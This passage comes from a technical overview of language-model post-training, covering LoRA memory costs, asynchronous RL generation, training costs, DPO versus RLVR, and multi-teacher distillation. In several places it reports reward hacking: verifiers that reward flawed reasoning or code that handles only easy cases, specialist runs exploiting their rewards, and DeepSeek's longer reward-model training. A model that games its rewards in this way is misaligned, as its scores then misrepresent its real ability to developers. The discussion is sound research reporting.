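Together, these small matrices are called an adapter. If the adapter adds 1% to the size of a 7B model, its 70 million trained parameters take 1.1 GB, on top of 14 GB for the frozen weights. DPO no longer needs a separate reference model, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model. Quantisation saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. At 4 bits each, they take 3.5 GB, so QLoRA, which combines quantisation with LoRA, needs about 5 GB in total. The table shows the memory for each method in GB, again excluding activations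 and generation.

| Method | All weights trained | LoRA | LoRA with 4-bit frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 | 30 | 9 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 140 | 29 | 8 |
| DPO | 126 | 15 | 5 |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 112 | 15 | 5 |

The LoRA figures for PPO assume that the value model is a second adapter on the frozen reward model. Real savings are smaller than these figures because LoRA barely reduces activation memory. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for long reasoning tasks, reports that LoRA with a rank of 128 cut GPU memory by roughly 70%, whereas the arithmetic above would give about 86%.

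LoRA also reduces computation. For an N × N matrix, full training takes about N² multiplications per token to calculate the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer and N² to calculate the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the gradient of the frozen weights and adds 6Nr multiplications for an adapter of rank r, so the total is 2N² + 6Nr instead of 3N². With N at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full training.

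### What LoRA costs in quality

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in every setting. In SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full training. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity and, in some settings, when batches were large. It also learned more slowly when the adapter covered only the attention layers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1.

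A small adapter may be enough for reinforcement learning that gives each answer a single score, because this training provides very little information. If each score is worth roughly one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reaches a different conclusion after comparing more than 12 methods. Rank-1 adapters severely limited improvement in reasoning, and standard LoRA did worse than variants such as DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Some of these variants beat full training. Both results can be true, since an adapter can have enough capacity and still be hard to train.

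Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full training, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the first comparison of LoRA and full training on classifying prompts by safety was inconclusive. After a better search for learning rates, LoRA gained 1.9 points and the two were equivalent, at 84.5% for LoRA and 84.1% for full training.

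The gap also seems small for long reasoning. In the *SRPO* experiments, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures, so models with similar scores may behave differently on inputs that the benchmarks don't cover.

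The evidence for quantised training is thinner. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the original QLoRA experiments did not establish that the method matches full 16-bit training at 33 and 65 billion parameters. Developers have most to gain at those sizes, since by the same arithmetic a 65B policy takes 1,040 GB with full training and about 43 GB with QLoRA.

None of these experiments compared LoRA with full training on preference pairs. The argument about information applies less clearly to DPO, because the answers in a pair usually come from other models and can give the policy far more than one bit of information. Still, Li's 7B models gained about 8 points on school mathematics from DPO with LoRA, so the combination can work. A developer short of memory can reasonably start with LoRA on all layers and run a new search for the learning rate, but the result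 may be worse than with full training.

### Why generation dominates online training

During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. During generation, it has to produce them one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and it has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. A GPU that reads 2,000 GB a second takes 7 milliseconds to read the 14 GB of weights in a 7B model. At that rate, it would need at least 102 seconds to generate an answer of 14,628 tokens, the average length that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3's reasoning.

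When a GPU generates many answers at once, it can read the model's weights from memory once per step for all of them. But each answer needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for one answer of 32,768 tokens takes about 4.3 GB, so memory limits how many long answers a GPU can generate in parallel.

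Ai2's reinforcement learning run for the 32B Olmo 3 Think used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, each with eight H100 GPUs. The training GPUs were still idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers to be generated. In one run that Ettinger and colleagues describe as broadly typical, the update took 125 seconds of a 1,000-second step. Speeding up the update would have saved almost no time, so Ai2's engineers worked on generation.

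### Keeping the GPUs busy

The simplest approach, static batching, gives each generating GPU a fixed set of prompts and waits until all the answers are finished. When a short answer ends, its place in the batch stays empty until the longest one is done. If the longest answer reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens and the average is 14,628, the wasted share of generation is:

(32,000 − 14,628) / 32,000 ≈ 54%

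This is an upper limit, since some batches contain no answer that long. Continuous batching avoids the waste by starting a new answer as soon as a place in the batch becomes free.

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate the next batch of answers while others train on the current one, so the answers come from a slightly older version of the policy. Ai2 allowed a lag of up to eight steps in the 32B run. The generation and training software also give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. To correct for this, Ai2 multiplies each token's term in the objective by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, capped at 2. A token with a training probability of 0.30 and a generation probability of 0.20 is weighted by 1.5.

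The generating GPUs also need the new weights after each update. Normally they finish all their current answers first, which again leaves most of them idle until the longest answer is done. With in-flight updates, they load the new weights in the middle of an answer and continue. Ai2 also keeps the existing KV cache, so a single answer can come from several versions of the policy. Ettinger and colleagues report that this did not hurt accuracy.

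A small benchmark measured the effect of each change, using one machine for generation and one for training, each with eight A100 GPUs. "Better threading" includes letting each generating process stop and restart without waiting for the others.

| System | Tokens per second | Share of memory bandwidth in use |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's system | 881 | 12.9% |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 14.3% |
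| With better threading as well | 1,358 | 19.9% |
| With in-flight updates as well | 2,949 | 43.2% |

Continuous batching alone raised throughput by only 11%, while in-flight updates more than doubled it, probably because refilling free places in the batch helps little if the GPUs still have to stop and empty the whole batch before every weight update. Generation is limited mainly by how fast the GPUs can read memory, so even the final system used only about 1% of the generating GPUs' arithmetic capacity, compared with 41% when Ai2 trained the 32B base model.

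The improvements also helped in real runs. One pass through the data for an early 7B model took 14 days on nine machines, or about 24,000 GPU-hours. With continuous batching and in-flight updates, Ai2 needed seven days on five machines, or about 6,700 GPU-hours.

Ai2 also uses active sampling to somewhat reduce the number of answers it generates. The system drops prompts whose answers all get the same score, because GRPO cannot learn from them, and draws new ones until the batch is full. DAPO, an earlier method, generated answers to three times as many prompts as it needed so that enough would probably remain after filtering.

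### Open training libraries

Developers can get most of these techniques from free software. The best-known libraries overlap a good deal, but they suit different projects.

| Library | Main developer | What it makes practical |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | SFT, DPO and many of its variants with short scripts, including LoRA on a single GPU |
| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | PPO with the policy, value, reward and reference models on separate groups of GPUs |
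| verl | ByteDance | Large online runs in which the same GPUs can alternate between generation and training |
| Open Instruct | Ai2 | Repeating the Tülu and Olmo recipes, with asynchronous training and in-flight updates |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | Online training of models too large for one machine, on NVIDIA's own software for splitting them up |

A project often uses more than one training library. Siri used TRL for SFT and preference training, then chose verl over NeMo RL for reinforcement learning because it seemed more stable and had better open-source support. Only the reinforcement learning stage needed batch sizes to be carefully adjusted to avoid running out of memory. Siri also tried several recent variants of GRPO and found little difference between them. Many of these variants correct for answers generated by an earlier version of the model, and Siri's setup kept generation and training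 closely in step, so there was little to correct.

For projects with less memory, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the TRL documentation, gives instructions for repeating Thinking Machines Lab's experiments.

The choice of software can affect cost as much as the choice of algorithm. Ai2 made SFT eight times faster by moving it from Open Instruct to OLMo-core, its pretraining library. OLMo-core did not yet support DPO or reinforcement learning, so Ai2 kept Open Instruct for those stages.

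### What documented runs cost

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first 32B Olmo 3 Think cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and the other base-model stages took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The table prices each post-training stage at the same rate, using the times and GPU counts they report.

| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
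|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates in parallel | 1,024 | 36 hours | 36,864 | $74,000 |
| DPO, one learning rate | 64 | Up to 18 hours | 1,152 | $2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 | 224 | 5 days | 26,880 | $54,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, extension for Olmo 3.1 | 224 | 21 days | 112,896 | $226,000 |

The two stretches of reinforcement learning together cost about $280,000, roughly 120 times as much as one DPO run. The extension came after the first release, so the $2.75 million does not include it.

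The DPO figure is lower than what a new project would pay. Ai2 trained with several learning rates, and cluster problems stretched the work over several days. It also had to generate 200,000 pairs of answers with long reasoning before training, which the table doesn't include. Reinforcement learning also has hidden costs. Ettinger and colleagues say that experiments were too long and expensive to test every dataset and algorithm, so they developed the data mixture on the 7B model and reused it for the 32B one. Staff, failed experiments and much of the evaluation would be extra costs for both methods.

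### Is post-training becoming more accessible?

Working alone, Siri completed every stage within weeks, from additional pretraining on reasoning data to reinforcement learning. Siri concludes that "sophisticated post-training is much more accessible" than it used to be. Eight GPUs running for four weeks would use 5,376 GPU-hours, about 4% of what Ai2 used for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3.1.

Lambert's November 2026 warning about frontier post-training points the other way. He compares its position with that of pretraining in early 2023. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate in which pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026. Lambert writes that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to "the core lever of frontier ..." in only 18 months.

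He attributes much of the growth to longer tasks. In a Microsoft AI training run, the median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went through 249 rounds of actions. Longer attempts need larger KV caches and make asynchronous training harder. At Olmo 3's rate of one update every 1,000 seconds, five updates would pass before a 93-minute attempt ended. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the result. Monitoring adds more computation, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of that used for the generation it monitors.

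The SemiAnalysis figures are shares of a growing total, so they don't show that any particular result has become more expensive. Ai2's improvements to generation made the same training cheaper, and Siri's project would have been much harder without the data and recipe that Hugging Face released for SmolLM3. Lambert has a stake in the argument, since he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research, and says solving the problem will take a lot of funding. But his examples of long tasks are specific, and Siri's results, which come from a 1B model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, don't refute them.

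In the conversation on Interconnects, Lambert says that DPO can still be an efficient use of compute for a team starting a new recipe. He says Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's. Adding reasoning was easier, but he thinks it left less room for improvement. He doubts that the R1 approach would have been useful for models of Olmo's size.

Most groups that can rent a few machines can therefore afford preference training, and the GPU time to repeat Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning would cost about $300,000. Neither budget would pay for much training on software tasks where a single attempt takes an hour and a half.

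## Combining preference training with verifiable-reward reinforcement learning

Preference training can improve any quality a judge recognises, including tone and clarity. RLVR can improve only what a program can check, but its rewards are harder to exploit. Most open recipes now use both, though developers disagree about the order. Ai2 trains on preference pairs before RLVR, NVIDIA has run the two at the same time, and DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last few hundred steps of training R1.

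### How a program checks an answer

A verifier is a program that turns an answer into a reward. Ettinger and colleagues used a different verifier for each kind of task in Olmo 3. For mathematics, the verifier puts the model's final answer in a standard form and uses SymPy, a computer algebra library, to compare it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The verifier doesn't check the working, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer also receives a reward of 1.

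For code, the verifier runs the model's program on a set of test cases. Ai2 tried both a partial-credit reward, equal to the share of tests passed, and an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If the best of several programs passes eight tests out of ten, the all-or-nothing reward gives every program 0, so GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. Partial credit separates the better programs from the worse ones, but it also rewards code that handles only the easy cases.

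Instruction-following prompts contain up to five constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Simple functions check whether the answer meets them, and an answer that meets only four out of five gets a reward of 0.

Verifiers can also grade agents, which work through a task in many steps. For the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA had the model edit an isolated copy of a software project to fix a reported problem, then ran tests on the edited code to assign a reward, again either 1 or 0.

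GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers to each prompt, so right-or-wrong rewards work best on problems of medium difficulty. Before training, Ai2 had the 7B Olmo model answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it got right more than five times. For *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu kept problems that its previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. Requiring that stronger models can solve a problem probably also removes some problems whose reference answers are wrong.

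About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning data are general chat, which often has no answer a program can check. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, scores the model's responses to these prompts between 0 and 1, using a reference answer where there is one. Ai2 calls the whole stage RLVR, but part of the reward is a judgement of quality, much like a reward model's score.

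### Preference training before RLVR

Ai2's Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR and the sequence of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In the conversation on Interconnects, Lambert says that Ai2 was trying to beat Meta's six-round post-training of Llama 3 but could not scale up its organisation in the same way. It settled on three stages that did different things and built on one another. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the preference stage raised the 8B model's average score by about six points.

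Olmo 3 kept the order of SFT, DPO, then RLVR, and Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the DPO stage was still worthwhile. They ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two versions of their 7B reasoning model, one after SFT alone and one after SFT followed by DPO on delta-learning pairs.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
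| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| **Average** | **70.1** | **72.7** | **71.9** | **74.1** |

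All three stages together gave the best average, and DPO alone beat RLVR alone. DPO's largest gains were in code and mathematics, but it slightly hurt instruction following. RLVR then improved instruction following by about six points but reversed some of DPO's gains in code.

RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT model's average and 1.4 to the DPO model's, so the averages don't support the claim by Ettinger and colleagues that RLVR brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. The gains from the two methods are nearly additive. The DPO model started with a higher average and kept most of that lead after RLVR.

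The figures come from single runs on a subset of Ai2's tests. The variation that Ettinger and colleagues measured when they repeated their tests suggests that retesting the same model would typically move its average by only about 0.2 points. Retraining it might move the average by more, but the table cannot show how much. GPQA, their noisiest test, accounts for a third of the three-stage model's lead over the one without DPO.

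The outcome also depended on the test. The DPO model kept its initial lead on AlpacaEval, where RLVR did not improve scores. The two models ended up level on Omega, a set of mathematics problems whose training version was in the RLVR data. The SFT model almost caught up on AIME 2025.

### Success within several attempts

One possible reason for DPO's advantage is that it widens the range of problems a model can sometimes solve. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for one problem:

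pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer 34% of the time. At 1%, this falls to 8%. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ in how much they can improve. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance on every problem. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first still scores 50% and the second scores almost 100%. Reinforcement learning can improve the second model more.

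On AIME 2024 and 2025, Olmo's 7B DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model for values of k up to 32. Ettinger and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because the DPO model's outputs were less varied (lower entropy). They cite earlier work suggesting that RLVR, under some conditions, mainly turns pass@k into pass@1, so that the model solves on the first attempt problems it could already solve within k attempts. If so, DPO gives RLVR more such problems to work on. RLVR can probably also raise pass@k itself, since pass@32 on AIME rose when Ai2 applied RLVR directly to the 7B base model.

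Preference training can also prepare a model for RLVR by making its answers shorter. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a separate reasoning trace, Ai2 compared DPO models trained with and without the length filter described earlier. The filter lowered mathematics scores at first, but the model trained with it scored higher after RLVR. The model trained without it showed signs of instability earlier. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the cause was the 8,000-token limit on answers in the 7B runs, because a concise model can fit more useful work within that limit.

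### What later stages take away

The 32B models show larger gains from RLVR, but also some clear losses. In the table, IFBench tests constraints that the model did not see in training, and PopQA tests factual recall. "Instruct" is Olmo 3.1 Instruct. "Think" is the reasoning model, which Ai2 released as Olmo 3 after 750 steps of RLVR and as Olmo 3.1 after 2,300 steps.

| Benchmark | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RLVR | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, 750 steps | Think, 2,300 steps |
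|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

In the Instruct model, RLVR more than doubled the AIME score but lowered the AlpacaEval score by ten points, over a third of the gain from DPO. In the Think model, the AlpacaEval score fell further the longer RLVR continued, and after 2,300 steps it had returned to the SFT score. PopQA scores followed the same pattern in both models. In the 7B Think model, however, the AlpacaEval score rose slightly during RLVR, from 50.6 to 52.1.

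These losses occurred even though an LLM judge scored chat answers during RLVR. They don't prove that people would like the final models less, because AlpacaEval is itself an automatic comparison. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores rise with answer length, so part of the Instruct model's jump to 57.9 may come from longer answers, which the model was supposed to avoid. They chose the final checkpoint by average score, answer length and their own impressions from using it.

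### Preference rewards during RLVR

Training a model only on a verifier's reward can neglect everything the verifier does not measure. For example, if a prompt asks for advice in under 100 words without commas, a useless answer that meets both constraints would get the full reward. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B SFT model on instruction-following checks alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. A run on mixed data, including chat scored by the judge, reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

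The mixed run earned lower training rewards on each kind of task than runs that specialised in that task, but it did as well or better on outside tests. This suggests that the specialised models were partly learning to exploit their rewards. But mixing can also slow learning. When Ai2 trained the 7B base model directly with RLVR, training reward rose in every area in the mixed run, but by less than in the single-subject runs.

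NVIDIA trained its earlier models on one kind of task at a time but came to favour mixing tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall, whereas training in stages often made the model worse at some tasks. The comparison is with an earlier generation of models, so other differences may explain part of the improvement. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports similar results with 21 training environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring answers. Training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 together brought steady gains.

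NVIDIA included preferences in this mixture by using a generative reward model to supply rewards throughout the RLVR stage of Nemotron 3 Super. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it describes sending each answer to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. A single update can therefore reinforce both a correct proof and a helpful reply.

Simultaneous training has practical limits. Software tasks take much longer to attempt than mathematics problems, so NVIDIA gave them a separate stage in Nemotron 3 Super to avoid delaying the rest. Adding environments also leaves fewer prompts for each one in an update of a given size. Nemotron 3 Super used 256 prompts per update, or about 12 per environment if spread evenly. Nemotron 3.5 Super used twice as many prompts. NVIDIA cites this dilution as a reason for training more than ten specialist models for Nemotron 3 Ultra and then combining them.

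### Preference rewards after reasoning training

DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning on reasoning and added general preferences later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a base model with RLVR and no SFT at all. The result, R1-Zero, was strong at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. They then built R1 in four steps and scored the model after each one:

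1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning (Dev1).
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (Dev2).
3. SFT on a larger set of examples, covering both reasoning and other tasks such as writing (Dev3).
4. Reinforcement learning with both verifiers and reward models (R1).

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
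| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The second step raised AIME by 15 points but hardly helped chat, with AlpacaEval up 6 points and Arena-Hard down 4. The last step mainly improved chat, adding 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard but less than 2 on AIME. R1 scored below R1-Zero on GPQA, but the drop came with the first SFT examples, long before any general preference reward was used.

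The last step ran for 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek used preference rewards and general prompts only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues found that longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer, to minimise interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek dropped pairs without a clear winner and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall.

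These precautions make the gains more credible, but the size of the Arena-Hard gain is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using the Arena-Hard prompt format, so the reward model learned from judgements resembling those in the test. The last step also continued training on reasoning tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

DeepSeek trained R1 on one human preference, reasoning in the intended language, using a reward that a program could compute. In both rounds of reinforcement learning, this reward equalled the share of words in the reasoning that were in that language. For an English prompt, reasoning with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.95. The reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

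Zhipu trained GLM-5 in a similar order but separated the stages more. After SFT, it trained the model on reasoning in mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, and then on agent tasks such as software engineering and web search. A general stage then targeted factual accuracy, empathy and quality in tasks such as writing and translation.

The general stage combines rules with scalar and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can write down. Generative reward models are harder to exploit than scalar ones but give noisier scores. Zhipu also used answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

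*GLM-5* acknowledges that training for one goal after another can weaken skills learned earlier. Zhipu therefore added a final step of on-policy distillation, in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers to help the model recover those skills. This supports NVIDIA's criticism of staged training, although Zhipu restored the skills afterwards instead of merging the stages.

NVIDIA has varied where it places preference training. Nemotron 3 Super used preference rewards during RLVR and then ended its training with a stage of RLHF alone. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 with Lambert, recalls in the Interconnects conversation that this last stage brought "pretty massive gains". Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes RLHF followed by several stages of agent training. One of the agent stages raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from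 48 to 56.

### Why most leading recipes dropped DPO

Ai2 treats DPO as a way to make a model more capable. According to Timbers, nearly all the other leading recipes since R1 have dropped it and instead include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning. R1, GLM-5 and the larger Nemotron models all still train on preferences, so the disagreement is about how to do it. The methods also overlap. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on newly generated answers checked by a program did about as well as GRPO in mathematics.

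Lambert's doubts about using R1's approach on Olmo suggest that model size is one possible explanation. Small models may gain more from imitation and contrast with stronger ones. Ai2's results support this idea only weakly. On the ten benchmarks in the ablation table, DPO raised the average of the 7B Think model by 2.6 points and that of the 32B model by 1.9. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 1.9 points is still a useful gain. Small models can also be trained without DPO, as NVIDIA did with the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, using SFT and RLVR. However, Lightning had first learned from a larger Nemotron model, which may have reduced its need for DPO.

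The size of the team probably matters more. A large company can assign separate groups to mathematics, code and search, and keep improving the training data for each. Lambert thinks this refinement leaves fewer flaws for DPO to fix than a recipe like Olmo's, which relies on outputs from other developers' models. DPO also suits a small budget because it needs far less GPU time than reinforcement learning.

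Timbers adds that some of these changes may follow fashion more than careful experiments. The published recipes partly support this, because a finished model shows that a recipe can work without DPO but not whether DPO would have improved it. Ai2's ablation tests this directly, but only for a 7B model and 1,000 steps of RLVR. A 2,300-step run from the 32B SFT checkpoint, as long as the one for Olmo 3.1 Think, would show whether DPO's advantage lasts or whether longer reinforcement learning makes DPO unnecessary. For a team that can only do a short run, the existing evidence favours doing DPO first.

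## Combining specialist models by distillation and merging

A model trained to chat, prove theorems, repair software and search the web can get worse at one of these tasks while it trains on another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect. Training on all the tasks in one run helps, as NVIDIA found, but each task then gets only a small share of every update. Several developers now train a separate specialist for each field and combine the specialists afterwards, either by distillation, in which a student model learns from the specialists as teachers, or by averaging their weights.

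### On-policy distillation, one token at a time

The simplest kind of distillation is SFT on answers generated by the teacher. The student is then trained only on the teacher's text, but later has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer. The teacher then computes next-token probabilities at every position in one pass over the finished text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With several teachers, this is usually called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), and each prompt goes to the specialist in its subject, such as mathematics.

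The quantity that training reduces at each position is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the possible next tokens v:

KL( π_S ‖ π_T ) = Σ π_S(v) · log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

π_S is the student and π_T the teacher. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms are −0.17, 0.12 and 0.14, so the divergence is about 0.09.

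Most developers estimate this sum from the one token the student wrote. That token's advantage is log( π_T / π_S ), which is +0.34 for the first token, −0.41 for the second and −0.69 for the third. Training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, because only the advantage is different. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while distillation gives each token its own. Distillation also needs no verifier, so it works for chat as well as mathematics.

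Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, whereas forward KL averages over the teacher's. For example, a teacher might open a proof in one of two good ways, about half the time each, and almost never in either of two bad ways (0.1% each). A student that always uses the same good opening has a reverse KL of 0.7, while a student that uses all four equally often has a reverse KL of 2.4. Forward KL is lower for the second student, because it heavily penalises a student for never using something the teacher often does. Reverse KL therefore suits a student that cannot copy everything, but it can also reduce variety.

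The estimate from a single token becomes unstable when the student writes a token the teacher would hardly ever write. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher one in a million, the advantage is about −12, which far outweighs the +0.34 above. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, tested remedies on a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics teacher. Plain on-policy distillation raised the student's average on three sets of competition problems from 41.3 to 46.8, limiting the extreme values raised it to 47.9, and their own method raised it to 49.9. The further the teacher's probability for a token falls below the student's, the more likely their method is to switch that token to forward KL. The method also has the student continue some answers that the teacher began.

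### MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and published its technical report the following month. The model has 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token. Xiaomi first gave it ordinary SFT, then trained about six specialists with reinforcement learning, in fields such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. In the last stage the student learned from all of them. Xiaomi also added an ordinary outcome reward to the distillation advantage, weighted by a constant α:

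A = log( π_T / π_S ) + α · A_outcome

The first term alone trains the student only to match its teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. Adding the outcome reward can train the student to outperform its teacher. The table shows some of the results. On both Arena-Hard tests, no specialist beat the student's starting checkpoint, so that checkpoint counts as the best teacher.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
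|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student improved on ten of Xiaomi's twelve benchmarks and matched or beat the best teacher on eight. On BrowseComp, it closed only about a third of the gap to the best teacher, which contradicts the claim in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the comparison whose lead came from SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

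Xiaomi compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which have the clearest teachers and checkable answers, and presented the result as a success for distillation. The comparison leaves out chat and agent tasks, where abilities are more likely to conflict.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek changed its method between two models. According to the notes for the conversation on Interconnects, V3.2 (December 2025) combined six specialists by SFT on their outputs, followed by one run of GRPO on mixed tasks. For V4 (April 2026), DeepSeek replaced the mixed run with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives each teacher a weight w_i and minimises the weighted sum of the divergences:

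L = Σ w_i · KL( π_S ‖ π_i )

DeepSeek trained each specialist in its own field with SFT and then GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties, so that the final model could have a fast mode and two slower ones.

DeepSeek calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from one token. In the example above, this means using 0.09 and its exact gradient every time, rather than a random draw from +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. This takes a lot of memory, because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and there are many teachers. To reduce this, DeepSeek saves only each teacher's last internal state for every token and recalculates the probabilities from it during training. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer has to be in GPU memory at a time.

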